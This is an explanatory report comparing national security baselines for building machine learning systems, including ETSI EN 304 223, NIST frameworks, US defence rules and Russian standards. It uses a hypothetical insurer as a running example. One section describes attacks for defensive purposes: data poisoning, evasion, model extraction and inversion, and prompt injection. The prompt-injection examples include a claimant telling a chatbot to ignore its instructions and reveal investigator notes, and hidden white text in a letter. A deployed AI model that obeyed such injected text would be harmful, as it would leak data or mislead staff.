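# Building security into machine learning systems: requirements, risk assessment, architecture and documentation in national baselines

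## What does it mean to build security into a machine learning system from the start?

A machine learning system is software that takes part of its behaviour from data. Instead of writing out rules, engineers run an algorithm over examples to produce a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output such as a forecast, a classification or a paragraph of text. The model and the databases, web interfaces, user accounts and servers around it make up an AI system. Building security in from the start means deciding what that system must protect and withstand before gathering data or choosing a model, and designing it accordingly, rather than looking for vulnerabilities after the product is finished. National cybersecurity authorities publish minimum requirements, called baselines, to encourage developers to do this work early.

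The baselines take most of their method from ordinary software engineering, which only partly suits machine learning models. A hypothetical insurer can illustrate the gaps. It trains a model on its past claims to flag likely fraud and rents a large language model to summarise claimants' letters.

### From the decision to build to retirement

Most of the shared vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which engineers usually cite as 22989, divides the life of an AI system into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Their *AI system life cycle processes* (2023), number 5338, describes the work within those stages.

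At inception, the organisation weighs requirements, risks and business needs, and decides whether to develop an AI system or a traditional one. For the insurer, a short list of fixed rules, such as flagging any claim that arrives within a week of the policy's start, might catch enough fraud, and anyone could read and check them.

If the insurer goes ahead with a model, it first sets requirements, such as how much fraud the model should catch and how many honest claims it may delay. Then it acquires data, in this case its past claims, and prepares them by cleaning the records and labelling each one as honest or fraudulent. In training, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels well enough. The team tests the model before deployment and keeps testing it afterwards.

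That last step, continuous validation, applies even to a model that doesn't learn in use, because conditions change. After a flood, incoming claims may stop resembling the archived ones (data drift), or fraudsters may change their habits so that a once innocent pattern should now be flagged (concept drift). Either may require the team to collect more data and retrain the model. ISO/IEC 5338 doesn't prescribe a single sequence of stages. They can overlap and repeat, a failed test can return the project to design, and different organisations can be responsible for different parts of the cycle. When the system is retired, somebody has to dispose of the data and the model.

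Only a few of the 33 processes in ISO/IEC 5338 are specific to AI, including data engineering and continuous validation. Some others, such as infrastructure management, carry over unchanged from the older software and systems standards, and many carry over with additions. Acquisition, for example, now has to cover buying data as well as products and services, and ISO/IEC warns that the contracting and acceptance of datasets is very difficult to formalise. An insurer that buys claims records will therefore struggle to specify what counts as a sound delivery, which complicates security.

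### The secure development lifecycle in ordinary software

Software engineers had a method for early security work long before AI baselines existed. The best-known version comes from Microsoft, where Bill Gates sent out a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" in January 2002. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), security engineer Michael Howard recalls a two-hour meeting with Gates about software vulnerabilities, after which he gave Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*. The company then halted Windows development and sent thousands of programmers to security training. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Steve Lipner, who ran much of the programme, dates the launch of the resulting Security Development Lifecycle to July 2004.

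Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how to build security into software phase by phase. In the requirements phase, a security adviser joins the product team, and the team writes its security objectives into the plan. In the design phase, the team settles the overall structure, identifies the components on which security depends, and records the attack surface, which is every point where an outsider can reach the software. The team also builds a threat model component by component, identifying which assets the software must protect, through which interfaces someone could reach them, what harm could follow, how likely that harm is, and what would reduce its likelihood.

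During implementation, developers follow coding standards, scan the source code with tools that detect known kinds of error, have other programmers review the code, and use "fuzzing", which feeds malformed inputs to a program to see what breaks. During verification, the team does another concentrated round of reviews and tests on the finished code. A security team from outside the project conducts a final review two to six months before completion. After release, the team issues patches and investigates each reported flaw to avoid repeating the mistake.

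Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's central security team ranked threat modelling highest among its security practices and penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break in, much lower. They argue that if penetration testing reveals many flaws at the end of development, the earlier phases have failed and developers should go back to them.

Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins Microsoft issued for products before and after the new process, over periods of one to two years, and found fewer afterwards. The web server in Windows Server 2003 needed only one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Microsoft did not install by default. They rightly called firm conclusions premature, since the company was counting its own bulletins and had no control group. *Musings* (2020), an editorial in a USENIX magazine for systems administrators, is blunter. It reports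 that 7,000 programmers went through the training and concludes that "It didn't work", because administrators still had to install patches all the time, even though the wave of worms slowed.

The two accounts mostly use different standards. Lipner and Howard thought software without vulnerabilities would probably never exist, and aimed for fewer of them and a quick response to the rest. The current US statement of the idea keeps these modest aims. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks developers to reduce the number of vulnerabilities, limit the damage from those that remain, and remove root causes. It also recommends "shifting left", or dealing with security early, because the same level of protection then costs less. This approach relies heavily on patches,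 and patching requires someone to find the faulty line of code.

### Where models strain the method

Much of the older method still applies. A stolen password opens an insurer's server whether or not a model runs on it. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) begin *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's extension of the framework to AI, by acknowledging that models inherit much of the same risk as any other digital system. They single out the blurred boundary between code and data as new.

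*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, written by agencies from 18 countries including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that training data defines how a system behaves. A reviewer could therefore read every line of an insurer's training code and find no fault, even though a few hundred of the claims used for training were mislabelled. Testing also gives weaker assurance than it does for conventional software, because a machine learning model's decisions are probabilistic. ISO/IEC 5338 acknowledges that formal tests of correctness can give only limited guarantees. A model that judges 97 claims in 100 correctly may be a commercial success, but an attacker would look for the kinds of claim it gets wrong.

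A flaw in a model's weights cannot be patched like a flaw in ordinary software, where a programmer changes the responsible line and ships a new version. Weights contain no such line. The developer can instead retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict what its outputs can trigger. Booth and colleagues add that the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), so source code version histories record only part of how a model was made.

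Language models bring a further problem because an input can act as an instruction. Ordinary software has a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form field and the program runs it. Programmers prevent this by passing the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text never runs. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the text it is processing, such as a claimant's letter, as one sequence.

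NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defences, such as training a model to rank instructions above data, as attempts to impose a distinction between the two on a technology that does not make one. The post considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate these attacks as fully as SQL injection, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick into misusing them. On that view, the sensible course is to limit those powers. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model, according to a passage of the post quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. This question belongs at the start of a project, because a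 team that first asks it during testing has already paid to build the system.

Finally, the model file itself can be dangerous. Engineers save a trained model by serialising it, which means converting it into a stream of bytes, and some file formats can run code when another machine loads them. The NCSC guidelines advise treating third-party models and weights as untrusted code, and scanning and isolating them, because they could let an attacker run commands on the machine that opens them. An insurer that downloads a free fraud model therefore takes a risk similar to installing software from an unknown source.

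Microsoft now regards its lifecycle as too narrow for AI. Microsoft (2026) lists entry points to an AI system, including prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, stored memory and model updates, and concludes that training data and weights need the same protection as source code. It also says that models and tools change faster than its traditional reviews can keep up with. The post is a vendor's argument and contains no incident figures, but its main points match what NIST and the NCSC had written earlier.

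### The main attacks

Six attacks recur throughout the baselines. Apart from the first, the cases here return to the imaginary insurer.

**Data poisoning** is the insertion or alteration of training data to change a model's behaviour. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a login model that an attacker has poisoned to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, so that anyone with the picture can log in. Poisoning is hard to catch. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, warns that developers who train on public data will probably discover it after training, "if at all".

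In an **evasion** attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output, without changing the model itself. A fraudster might submit small variations of one false claim, changing the date and the amount, until the model fails to flag one.

**Direct prompt injection** is text that a user types to make a language model follow the user's instructions instead of the developer's. If the insurer also let customers chat with its language model, a claimant could tell it to ignore its previous instructions and print the investigator's notes.

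**Indirect prompt injection** has the same aim, but the text arrives inside a document or web page that the model processes. A claimant could add a line in white type on a white page, instructing any system that summarises the letter to describe the claim as checked and urgent. An employee could then ask for a summary in good faith without noticing anything odd.

**Model extraction** is copying a model by querying it. If the insurer offers its fraud score to brokers through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests, a rival could submit thousands of made-up claims, record the scores and use both to train a copy. A fraudster could do the same, then use the copy to practise evading detection without the insurer seeing the attempts.

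**Model inversion** is inferring sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. Someone who knows most of a neighbour's insurance claim but not the medical diagnosis could query the model with each possible diagnosis and see which one gets the most confident score, without access to the archive of claims on the insurer's server.

### Requirement, threat, risk and control

The baselines depend on distinguishing requirements, threats, risks and controls, terms that people often use loosely. A security requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must protect, prevent or withstand, such as "no text in a claimant's letter may cause a payment". A threat is a way someone could defeat that requirement, such as hiding an instruction in the letter in white type on a white page. The risk combines how likely that is with how much harm it would do, so it depends on the setting.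 The hidden instruction is a nuisance if the summary of the letter only goes to a clerk, but it causes a serious loss if it triggers a bank transfer. A control is a measure that reduces the risk, such as giving the language model no access to the payment system or requiring a person to approve each transfer.

Documents still differ on what risk assessment covers. ETSI's standard defines it as identifying, analysing and mitigating threats, so choosing controls is part of the assessment. Elsewhere, the assessment often ends with a judgement of likelihood and harm, and choosing controls is a separate, later step.

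### Who is responsible

ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys or maintains it within an organisation's infrastructure. A data custodian controls data permissions and integrity, and sets policies for how the data are used. One organisation can hold several roles, and a system can have more than one data custodian.

The insurer is both developer and system operator for its fraud model, and the department that manages the claims archive is the data custodian. For the language model, the supplier is the developer and the insurer is the operator. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on its own letters, it becomes a developer as well. Such supply chains are now common. The NCSC guidelines state that users at the end of the chain rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks they take on, and that providers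 of components should therefore take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain.

### Four things to follow through a project

The most important products of this security work are the requirements, the risk result, the architecture and the documentation. Assessors use the requirements to decide which threats to consider. Designers use the risk result, a judgement of how likely and how harmful each threat is, to decide where to focus. They then choose the architecture, which consists of the model and the components, connections and permissions around it. Changes to the architecture can in turn change the risks and requirements. If the insurer later connects the summariser to its payment system, the old risk result no longer describes the system, and the insurer may need to add a requirement.

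Documentation connects requirements, risk assessment and architecture over the years and across the organisations involved. It matters more for models than for ordinary software because so little of a model's history can be read from the finished file. If developers cannot apply secure development practices to part of a model, Booth and colleagues ask them to at least record which part.

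## Which national baselines exist, and how binding is each?

Most national baselines for AI security are voluntary. An insurer in London or Tallinn could train its fraud model without consulting one, although data protection law and financial supervision would still apply. A baseline gains force when legislators refer to it in a law, a customer writes it into a contract, or a government orders its own departments to follow it. The wording alone is a poor guide to whether a baseline is binding, because some voluntary texts use "shall" throughout and some mildly worded guidance accompanies mandatory duties.

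### From joint guidelines to a European Standard

The European baseline began as British and American advice. In November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with 21 partner bodies. The partners included Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, two Japanese government offices and South Korea's intelligence service. No Chinese or Russian agency signed. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic helped to draft the guidelines, which offer advice that covers companies like them.

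The guidelines cover every kind of machine learning. The agencies wrote them mainly for providers who use a hosted model or reach one through an external API, which describes the insurer and its letter summariser well. The guidelines have no legal force. The agencies offer the text "as is", accept no liability for its use, and acknowledge that not every guideline will suit every organisation. The guidelines also describe a careful provider instead of setting requirements, so an auditor would struggle to fail anybody against a sentence such as "You are confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI."

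The British government reworked the advice into a voluntary code of practice, published in January 2025. According to *A world first* (2026), an article in the magazine of the standards body ETSI, the two British documents drew comments from hundreds of organisations and from government departments in more than 20 countries. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025.

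A technical specification needs only the approval of the responsible ETSI committee. To become a European Standard, the text had to go through a longer procedure, in which ETSI gathered comments from industry, governments and academics through the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. ETSI adopted the result, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, just over two years after the guidelines came out.

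Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can issue European Standards. Once one of them adopts a standard, the national standards body of each member country has to publish the same text as a national standard, or endorse it, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. For EN 304 223, ETSI gave these bodies until 31 March 2026 to announce the standard and until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting standards. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body lists the Estonian edition, EVS-EN 304 223, as valid from 31 December 2025, 23 days after ETSI adopted the standard.

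These deadlines bind only the standards bodies. EU legislation defines standards, including national ones, as specifications that people don't have to follow. In EN 304 223, "shall" marks what a developer must do to claim that it meets the standard, but the standard doesn't require anyone to make that claim.

A contract can make EN 304 223 binding. If an insurer's agreement with the supplier of its language model requires conformity with the standard, the supplier owes the insurer compliance with every "shall" that applies to developers. Such a clause is fairly easy to write because conformity does not depend on any of the 25 other documents the standard cites, including ISO/IEC's standard for information security management. The standard's scope is broad and includes generative AI and other deep neural networks, but ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems purely for research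 and never deploy them.

EU law could also give the ETSI standard more weight, but so far it has not. When the European Commission requests a standard in support of a regulation and lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*, the standard is called "harmonised", and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Estonian catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists "None" under related directives or regulations. ETSI describes the standard as positioned to support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act and has published a document that maps one onto the other. The mapping helps compliance teams see how the two correspond, but a court or regulator need not accept it.

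### The American documents

The United States has no single counterpart to EN 304 223. Most of its civilian guidance comes from NIST, which cannot regulate software companies, so the guidance's legal weight depends on how the White House uses it.

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) covers software in general. NIST's project web page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, presents the practices as a starting point for organisations to adapt, and explicitly not as a checklist. For several years, though, the framework had force in federal purchasing, because two Biden administration memoranda required agencies to collect signed attestations from software producers that they followed secure development practices drawn from the SSDF.

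That duty ended on 23 January 2026, when the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded both memoranda. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB's new memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), makes each agency head responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network. An agency can still write the SSDF into a contract, but a company that sells a fraud model to two agencies may now face two different sets of requirements, or none. OMB had a point that a signed form doesn't make software secure, but the old rule gave sellers one set of requirements to meet.

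The attestation duty ended while NIST was still revising the framework. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025) presents the draft of 17 December 2025, by Booth and colleagues, as a response to Executive Order 14306. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, a week after the duty ended. In a presentation on the update, NIST gave 31 March 2026 as the target for the final text.

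NIST seems to have missed that date. Its project page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as final, and NIST's latest news item about the framework was the December draft. A contract that cites "the SSDF" should therefore give a version number.

The AI supplement, SP 800-218A, is final. Booth and colleagues published it on 26 July 2024 for three audiences: producers of AI models, producers of systems that use those models, and organisations that buy the systems. It concerns generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. It therefore covers the insurer's language model but not the small fraud classifier. Developers have to read it with the SSDF because it only adds to the practices in version 1.1. If version 1.2 replaces version 1.1, the supplement will refer to an outdated edition until NIST revises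 it.

NIST's third project would suit the fraud model better, but it is unfinished. The agency maintains a large general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and is preparing overlays that select and adapt those controls for particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project page, lists five intended cases:

- adapting and using a generative model, such as a language model that serves as an assistant
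- using and fine-tuning a predictive model
- running a single AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself
- running several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

Fraud scoring belongs to the second case, which is the furthest along. NIST published a concept paper for the whole series in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive models in January 2026. It had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but on 20 October 2026 the page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. Even the finished overlays will be optional, as NIST says in its answers to questions about the project that organisations "are not required to use" them.

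### Why some American documents now say "SI"

Until October 2026, NIST called this project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. The new name follows from the White House's executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. The order requires federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

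The new label "SI" covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to the full text of the order in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. "Predictive SI" in a NIST document therefore includes the insurer's fraud classifier. The label invites misunderstanding because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

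Agencies don't have to change older documents, so SP 800-218A keeps "AI" in its title, and the overlay project's page mixes the two terms. Giella reports that some agencies still use "AI" in new material. The legal definition could also change, because the Hindustan Times text gives Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one to the president. Only an act of Congress or a further presidential decision would replace the current definition.

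### Rules for American military and intelligence systems

The second version of the Defense Department's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) describes its contents as guidance and best practice, and lets the people in charge of a system select the measures that are appropriate and feasible. It covers AI systems that the department operates, or that contractors operate on its behalf, from purchase to disposal. It doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but the department wants organisations to use it when they upgrade a system and in their annual review of controls.

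The guide accompanies compulsory duties. Every department system, with or without AI, has to go through assessment and authorisation, in which an official decides whether to accept the risk of running it. A memorandum of October 2023 also requires the department's organisations to choose their controls from the set for national security systems, even for systems outside that category. A system owner who departs from the standard controls has to record the deviation in the security plan and track any unmitigated risk until it is resolved. A team could therefore skip one of the guide's recommendations, but it would still need authorisation, and the official would see the gap.

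A stricter baseline may follow. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to establish "baseline AI security practices" for military, intelligence and other national security agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates the signature to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 October. Four senior officials, including the National Cyber Director, review the text before publication, for which Trump set no date. There was no public sign of the baseline by early December.

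The memorandum binds federal agencies and gives nobody a right to sue. It will affect companies through their contracts. The White House wants agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no supplier can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, and any exception can last a year at most. Because those policies include rigorous security measures and testing, a supplier that kept falling short on security could lose its federal contracts, which is a heavier sanction than any NIST can impose. Agencies would have to decide what counts as a pattern of violations.

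### Russia

Russia's baseline for secure software development is the national standard GOST R 56939-2024, which replaced a 2016 edition and took effect in December 2024. It describes 25 processes for software in general, from planning to the withdrawal of a product. Russian authorities have also drafted a standard that extends it to AI, but the draft is not binding, so the general standard is the better starting point.

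As in Europe, national standards in Russia are voluntary unless a legal act refers to them. Order 117 of the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), in force since March 2026, refers to the GOST standard. The order sets compulsory rules for information systems in state bodies, state enterprises and state institutions. These organisations must apply the standard when they write their own software for such systems. The order also contains rules on using AI in them.

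A private insurer that runs no state system would fall outside Order 117. It would still have reason to read the AI security recommendations that the Bank of Russia issued in June 2026, because the bank also supervises insurers. The recommendations carry no penalty of their own, but a supervised firm will rarely want its supervisor to know that it ignored them.

### Germany, Singapore and East Asia

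Germany had the same September deadline as Estonia for adopting EN 304 223. Its BSI also publishes its own guidance, including *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023), which ETSI cites in the standard. The BSI's AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (2021) is closer to a baseline. It sets minimum criteria, which an auditor can check, for AI services that run in the cloud. The audit is voluntary, though a customer can insist on it.

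The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures. Both are voluntary and are meant mainly for owners of AI systems. The guidelines divide the AI life cycle into five stages, much as the European Standard does. ETSI has mapped its own requirements to the guidelines and to NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI, so a company that operates in both Europe and Singapore can reuse much of its work.

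China has a closer equivalent in GB/T 45654-2025, its basic security requirements for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but the providers it addresses must also follow binding 2023 rules on generative AI. The Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", and much of the standard concerns the content a model may generate for the public. The standard would have little bearing on the insurer's fraud scores.

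Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries issued in April 2024, are voluntary and treat security as one of ten principles. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but mainly covers transparency, safety and high-impact uses of AI. Neither text is a technical security baseline like EN 304 223.

### ISO/IEC 27090 and a comparison

International bodies acted later than national ones. ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It contains recommendations but no requirements, so a company can't claim conformity with it as it can with EN 304 223. Countries can also choose whether to adopt an ISO/IEC standard, whereas national standards bodies must adopt a European Standard. ISO/IEC 27090 may still be useful to a multinational company because it isn't tied to a single jurisdiction.

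The table compares the main documents. Those organised by project stage show a team what to do next, while those organised by process suit an organisation that already has departments for purchasing, testing or incident response and wants to know what each should add.

| Baseline | Issuer and date | Who or what it covers | Binding? | Organised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | NCSC, US and other agencies, November 2023 | Providers of any machine learning system | No | Stage (four) |
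| AI cyber security code of practice | British government, January 2025 | Organisations that develop or operate AI systems | No | Stage (five) |
| EN 304 223 (earlier TS 104 223) | ETSI, December 2025 (April 2025) | Developers, system operators and data custodians, except for pure research | Only through a law or contract | Stage (five) |
| SSDF 1.1 | NIST, February 2022 | Software producers | Only through a contract since January 2026 | Process (four groups of practices) |
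| SP 800-218A | Booth and colleagues, July 2024 | Producers and buyers of generative AI | Only through a contract | Process, as in the SSDF |
| SP 800-53 overlays for "SI" | NIST, no public draft by October 2026 | AI developers and users | No | Use case (five) |
| AI tailoring guide | DoD, July 2025 | AI systems run by or for the department | Guide no, authorisation yes | Stage |
| Baseline under NSPM-11 | White House order, June 2026 | National security agencies | The order binds agencies | Not yet public |
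| GOST R 56939-2024 | Russian national standard, December 2024 | Software developers | Only through a legal act or contract | Process (25) |
| Order 117 | FSTEC, in force March 2026 | Information systems of Russian state organisations | Yes | Process |
| AI cloud criteria catalogue | German BSI, 2021 | Providers of AI cloud services | No | Subject |
| *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, October 2024 | Owners of AI systems | No | Stage (five) |
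| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC, October 2026 | Organisations that develop or use AI | No | Threat |

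## Which security requirements apply at each stage of development?

ETSI divides EN 304 223 into 72 numbered provisions: 26 for design, 31 for development, five for deployment, eight for maintenance and two for the end of a system's life. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations. A company that wants to claim conformity will therefore do most of the work before anyone uses the system. Very little of the text can be copied directly into a project plan, though, because the standard covers every kind of AI system and can't specify what a particular one has to protect.

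### From a wish to a requirement

ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. No test could show that a system meets this requirement, and ETSI concedes in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply. Each project therefore has to replace 5.1.2-2 with narrower requirements of its own.

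Security requirements come from the business need, the sensitivity of the data, the law and the organisation's own rules. Under 5.1.2-1 (shall), developers or operators document the business need and the security risks while they are still deciding whether to create the system. If the data custodian belongs to the developer's organisation, it takes part in the discussion of requirements and data (5.1.2-1.1, shall). Booth and colleagues advise organisations to collect requirements from laws, contracts and internal policies once and share them, so that each team doesn't repeat the search. They also suggest extending the organisation's existing data classification scheme.

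The Bank of Russia's recommendations to financial firms, *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности*, start from the system's purpose and the value of the information it handles. Firms then choose security properties from a list that includes the traditional integrity, confidentiality and availability, as well as resilience during an incident and, where relevant, enough explainability to interpret what the model does.

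Suppose the insurer wants to let brokers query its fraud model, and a manager writes that "outsiders must not learn anything about our claimants from it". Nobody can test whether the system meets that requirement. The team asks what brokers need and learns that they only have to know whether to hold a claim back, so the interface can return low, medium or high instead of an exact score. ETSI's implementation guide, a 2025 companion to the standard with worked examples, recommends the same substitution for fraud detection, because exact scores can show which combinations of facts the model reacts to.

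The team also needs a limit on requests. The busiest broker submits about 20 claims a day, so 40 requests per account leaves room to spare. A thief who needed 5,000 answers to copy the model would take 125 days with one account. The claims archive contains medical diagnoses, which European data protection law places among the most sensitive personal data, so the requirement has to mention them. Finally, the company's own rules forbid a team to approve its own work. The manager's sentence becomes three:

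- The broker interface returns one of three risk levels and never a number.
- It accepts at most 40 requests per account per day.
- A tester from outside the project, who knows everything about 200 archived claims except the diagnosis, guesses the diagnosis no more often with the interface than without it, give or take a margin for chance that the team fixes beforehand.

Because each requirement has a known origin, the team can tell when to change it. If a much larger broker signs up, the limit of 40 has to rise, but the ban on exact scores can stay. A thief with ten accounts could still collect the 5,000 answers in under two weeks, so the insurer also needs a rule on who can open an account. ETSI's guide suggests a comparable limit of "X requests per minute per user" and leaves the company to set X.

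Some Russian researchers would go further and accept a requirement only if a tool exists to check it. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026), in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* ("Developing secure software that implements AI technologies"), present the draft Russian standard on AI at a forum on trusted AI. They observe that people already ignore proposals for AI self-regulation that lack clear criteria and means of checking. Their employer, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote the draft and builds such tools, so it has an interest in the rule. The rule can also delay protection. In May 2026 the institute had finished its test for vulnerability to data poisoning but was still working on its defences, so developers who waited for the tools would have had to train without a defence.

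### Preparing the data

The first requirements concern staff. Organisations shall include AI security in their staff training and adapt it to each role (5.1.1-1 and 5.1.1-1.1). The clerk who labels the insurer's old claims as honest or fraudulent needs to know that a wrong label can change the model, but does not need the secure coding course that 5.1.1-2.2 (shall) prescribes for developers.

The central provision on data, 5.2.1-4.1 (shall), requires developers, data custodians and system operators to check and sanitise data and inputs, which means removing errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. They must repeat this whenever they revise the model after user feedback or because it keeps learning in use. ETSI lets them choose which checks to use.

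The Bank of Russia is more specific. It suggests tracing where the data came from, looking for false entries and for protected information included without consent, verifying the labels, and checking structure and format. It also advises firms to run these checks immediately before training, which leaves little time for anyone to alter the data, and to repeat them after cleaning, because cleaning can introduce new anomalies.

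Labels need particular care in fraud detection because they depend on human judgement. The Russian draft calls for cross-annotation, in which several people label the same records. At the insurer, two assessors could label each doubtful claim separately and discuss any disagreements. That would expose one careless or bribed assessor, but it wouldn't help if both had seen the same forged invoice. Booth and colleagues add checks on whether the data are too homogeneous and whether a person has looked at them. They also suggest including examples of attacks in the training and test data (PW.3.3 in their numbering), under separate controls because attack examples that stray into other data can poison it.

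Provision 5.2.1-4 of EN 304 223 requires developers, operators, custodians and end-users to protect sensitive data, such as training and test sets, against unauthorised access. It is the only provision in the standard that places a duty directly on end-users, meaning employees and consumers who use the system. Developers must add "proportionate" protections where training data or weights could be confidential (5.2.1-4.2). ETSI's guide suggests encryption in storage and in transit, permissions by job role, and automatic alerts for unusual access.

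The strongest protection is to leave data out. Data custodians shall ensure that the intended use of a system suits the sensitivity of its data (5.1.2-5), so the insurer's claims department has grounds to withhold diagnoses from the version that brokers query. That version then couldn't leak them directly, although someone might still infer them from treatment costs. Withholding them would also make the team's third requirement much easier to meet. Similarly, the Bank of Russia says that a firm that has a supplier train a model on its data should hand over cleaned, anonymised or synthetic records (artificial ones that resemble the originals).

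### Training

Developers shall create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, separated from everything else by technical barriers (5.2.2-3). The same provision requires least privilege, so each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Training data that are not public shall be present only in the training and development environments. An engineer who copies a non-public claims archive from these environments to a laptop outside them violates this requirement, even if the data never leak.

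ETSI's guide recommends more than the standard requires. In its fraud detection example, a software company uses anonymised or synthetic transactions during development and lets an automated pipeline move a tested model into live use after approval. Data scientists can access the training data, and a different group of engineers can tune the model. A company with one engineer can't divide the work like that, which is presumably why provision 5.2.2-1 (shall) requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and choose "appropriate" measures.

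Booth and colleagues pay more attention to the weights. They recommend storing weights separately from training data and allowing only indirect access to them, such as through a program that runs the model without releasing the file. They also ask organisations to consider barring all human access. They recommend separate storage for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. With these files kept apart, one stolen account would expose less. These precautions suit a company whose weights cost millions to produce. For the insurer's small classifier, a short list of people who may open the file would probably be enough.

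Training software carries its own risk. Engineers rarely write training code from scratch; they use frameworks, large libraries that handle the mathematics. EN 304 223 covers these only through the general duty to follow secure supply chain processes (5.2.3-1, shall, for developers and operators). Padaryan and colleagues describe a separate process for secure training (5.27), which is meant to keep the training environment from introducing flaws into the model. It requires developers to use trusted frameworks, protect the training environment, measure training quality and follow a written procedure. The institute offers two trusted frameworks, TrustFlow and TrustTorch, built on TensorFlow and PyTorch. An insurer applying this requirement would have to decide whose assurance to accept, because the presentation gives no criteria for what makes a framework trusted.

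### Testing before release

EN 304 223 requires two rounds of testing. As part of a security assessment, developers shall test every model, application and system they release (5.2.5-1). System operators shall test again before deployment, with the developer's support (5.2.5-2). The standard only recommends that both use independent testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1) and that developers pass their findings to operators (5.2.5-3). It also recommends that developers check whether outputs let users reconstruct the model or its training data (5.2.5-4) or give them unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4.1). A developer could therefore meet the mandatory testing requirements with a short in-house test and without sharing the results.

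In ETSI's guide, testers try out the threats identified in the threat model. In its examples, they submit false transactions designed to evade a fraud detector, or send a PDF with hidden instructions to a chatbot that handles job applications. In the fraud example, the developer tells operators that the model catches fewer evasion attempts when the payment goes to a vendor the customer has used before. The insurer would want this kind of finding from a supplier, because it could then have a person review claims from familiar repair shops.

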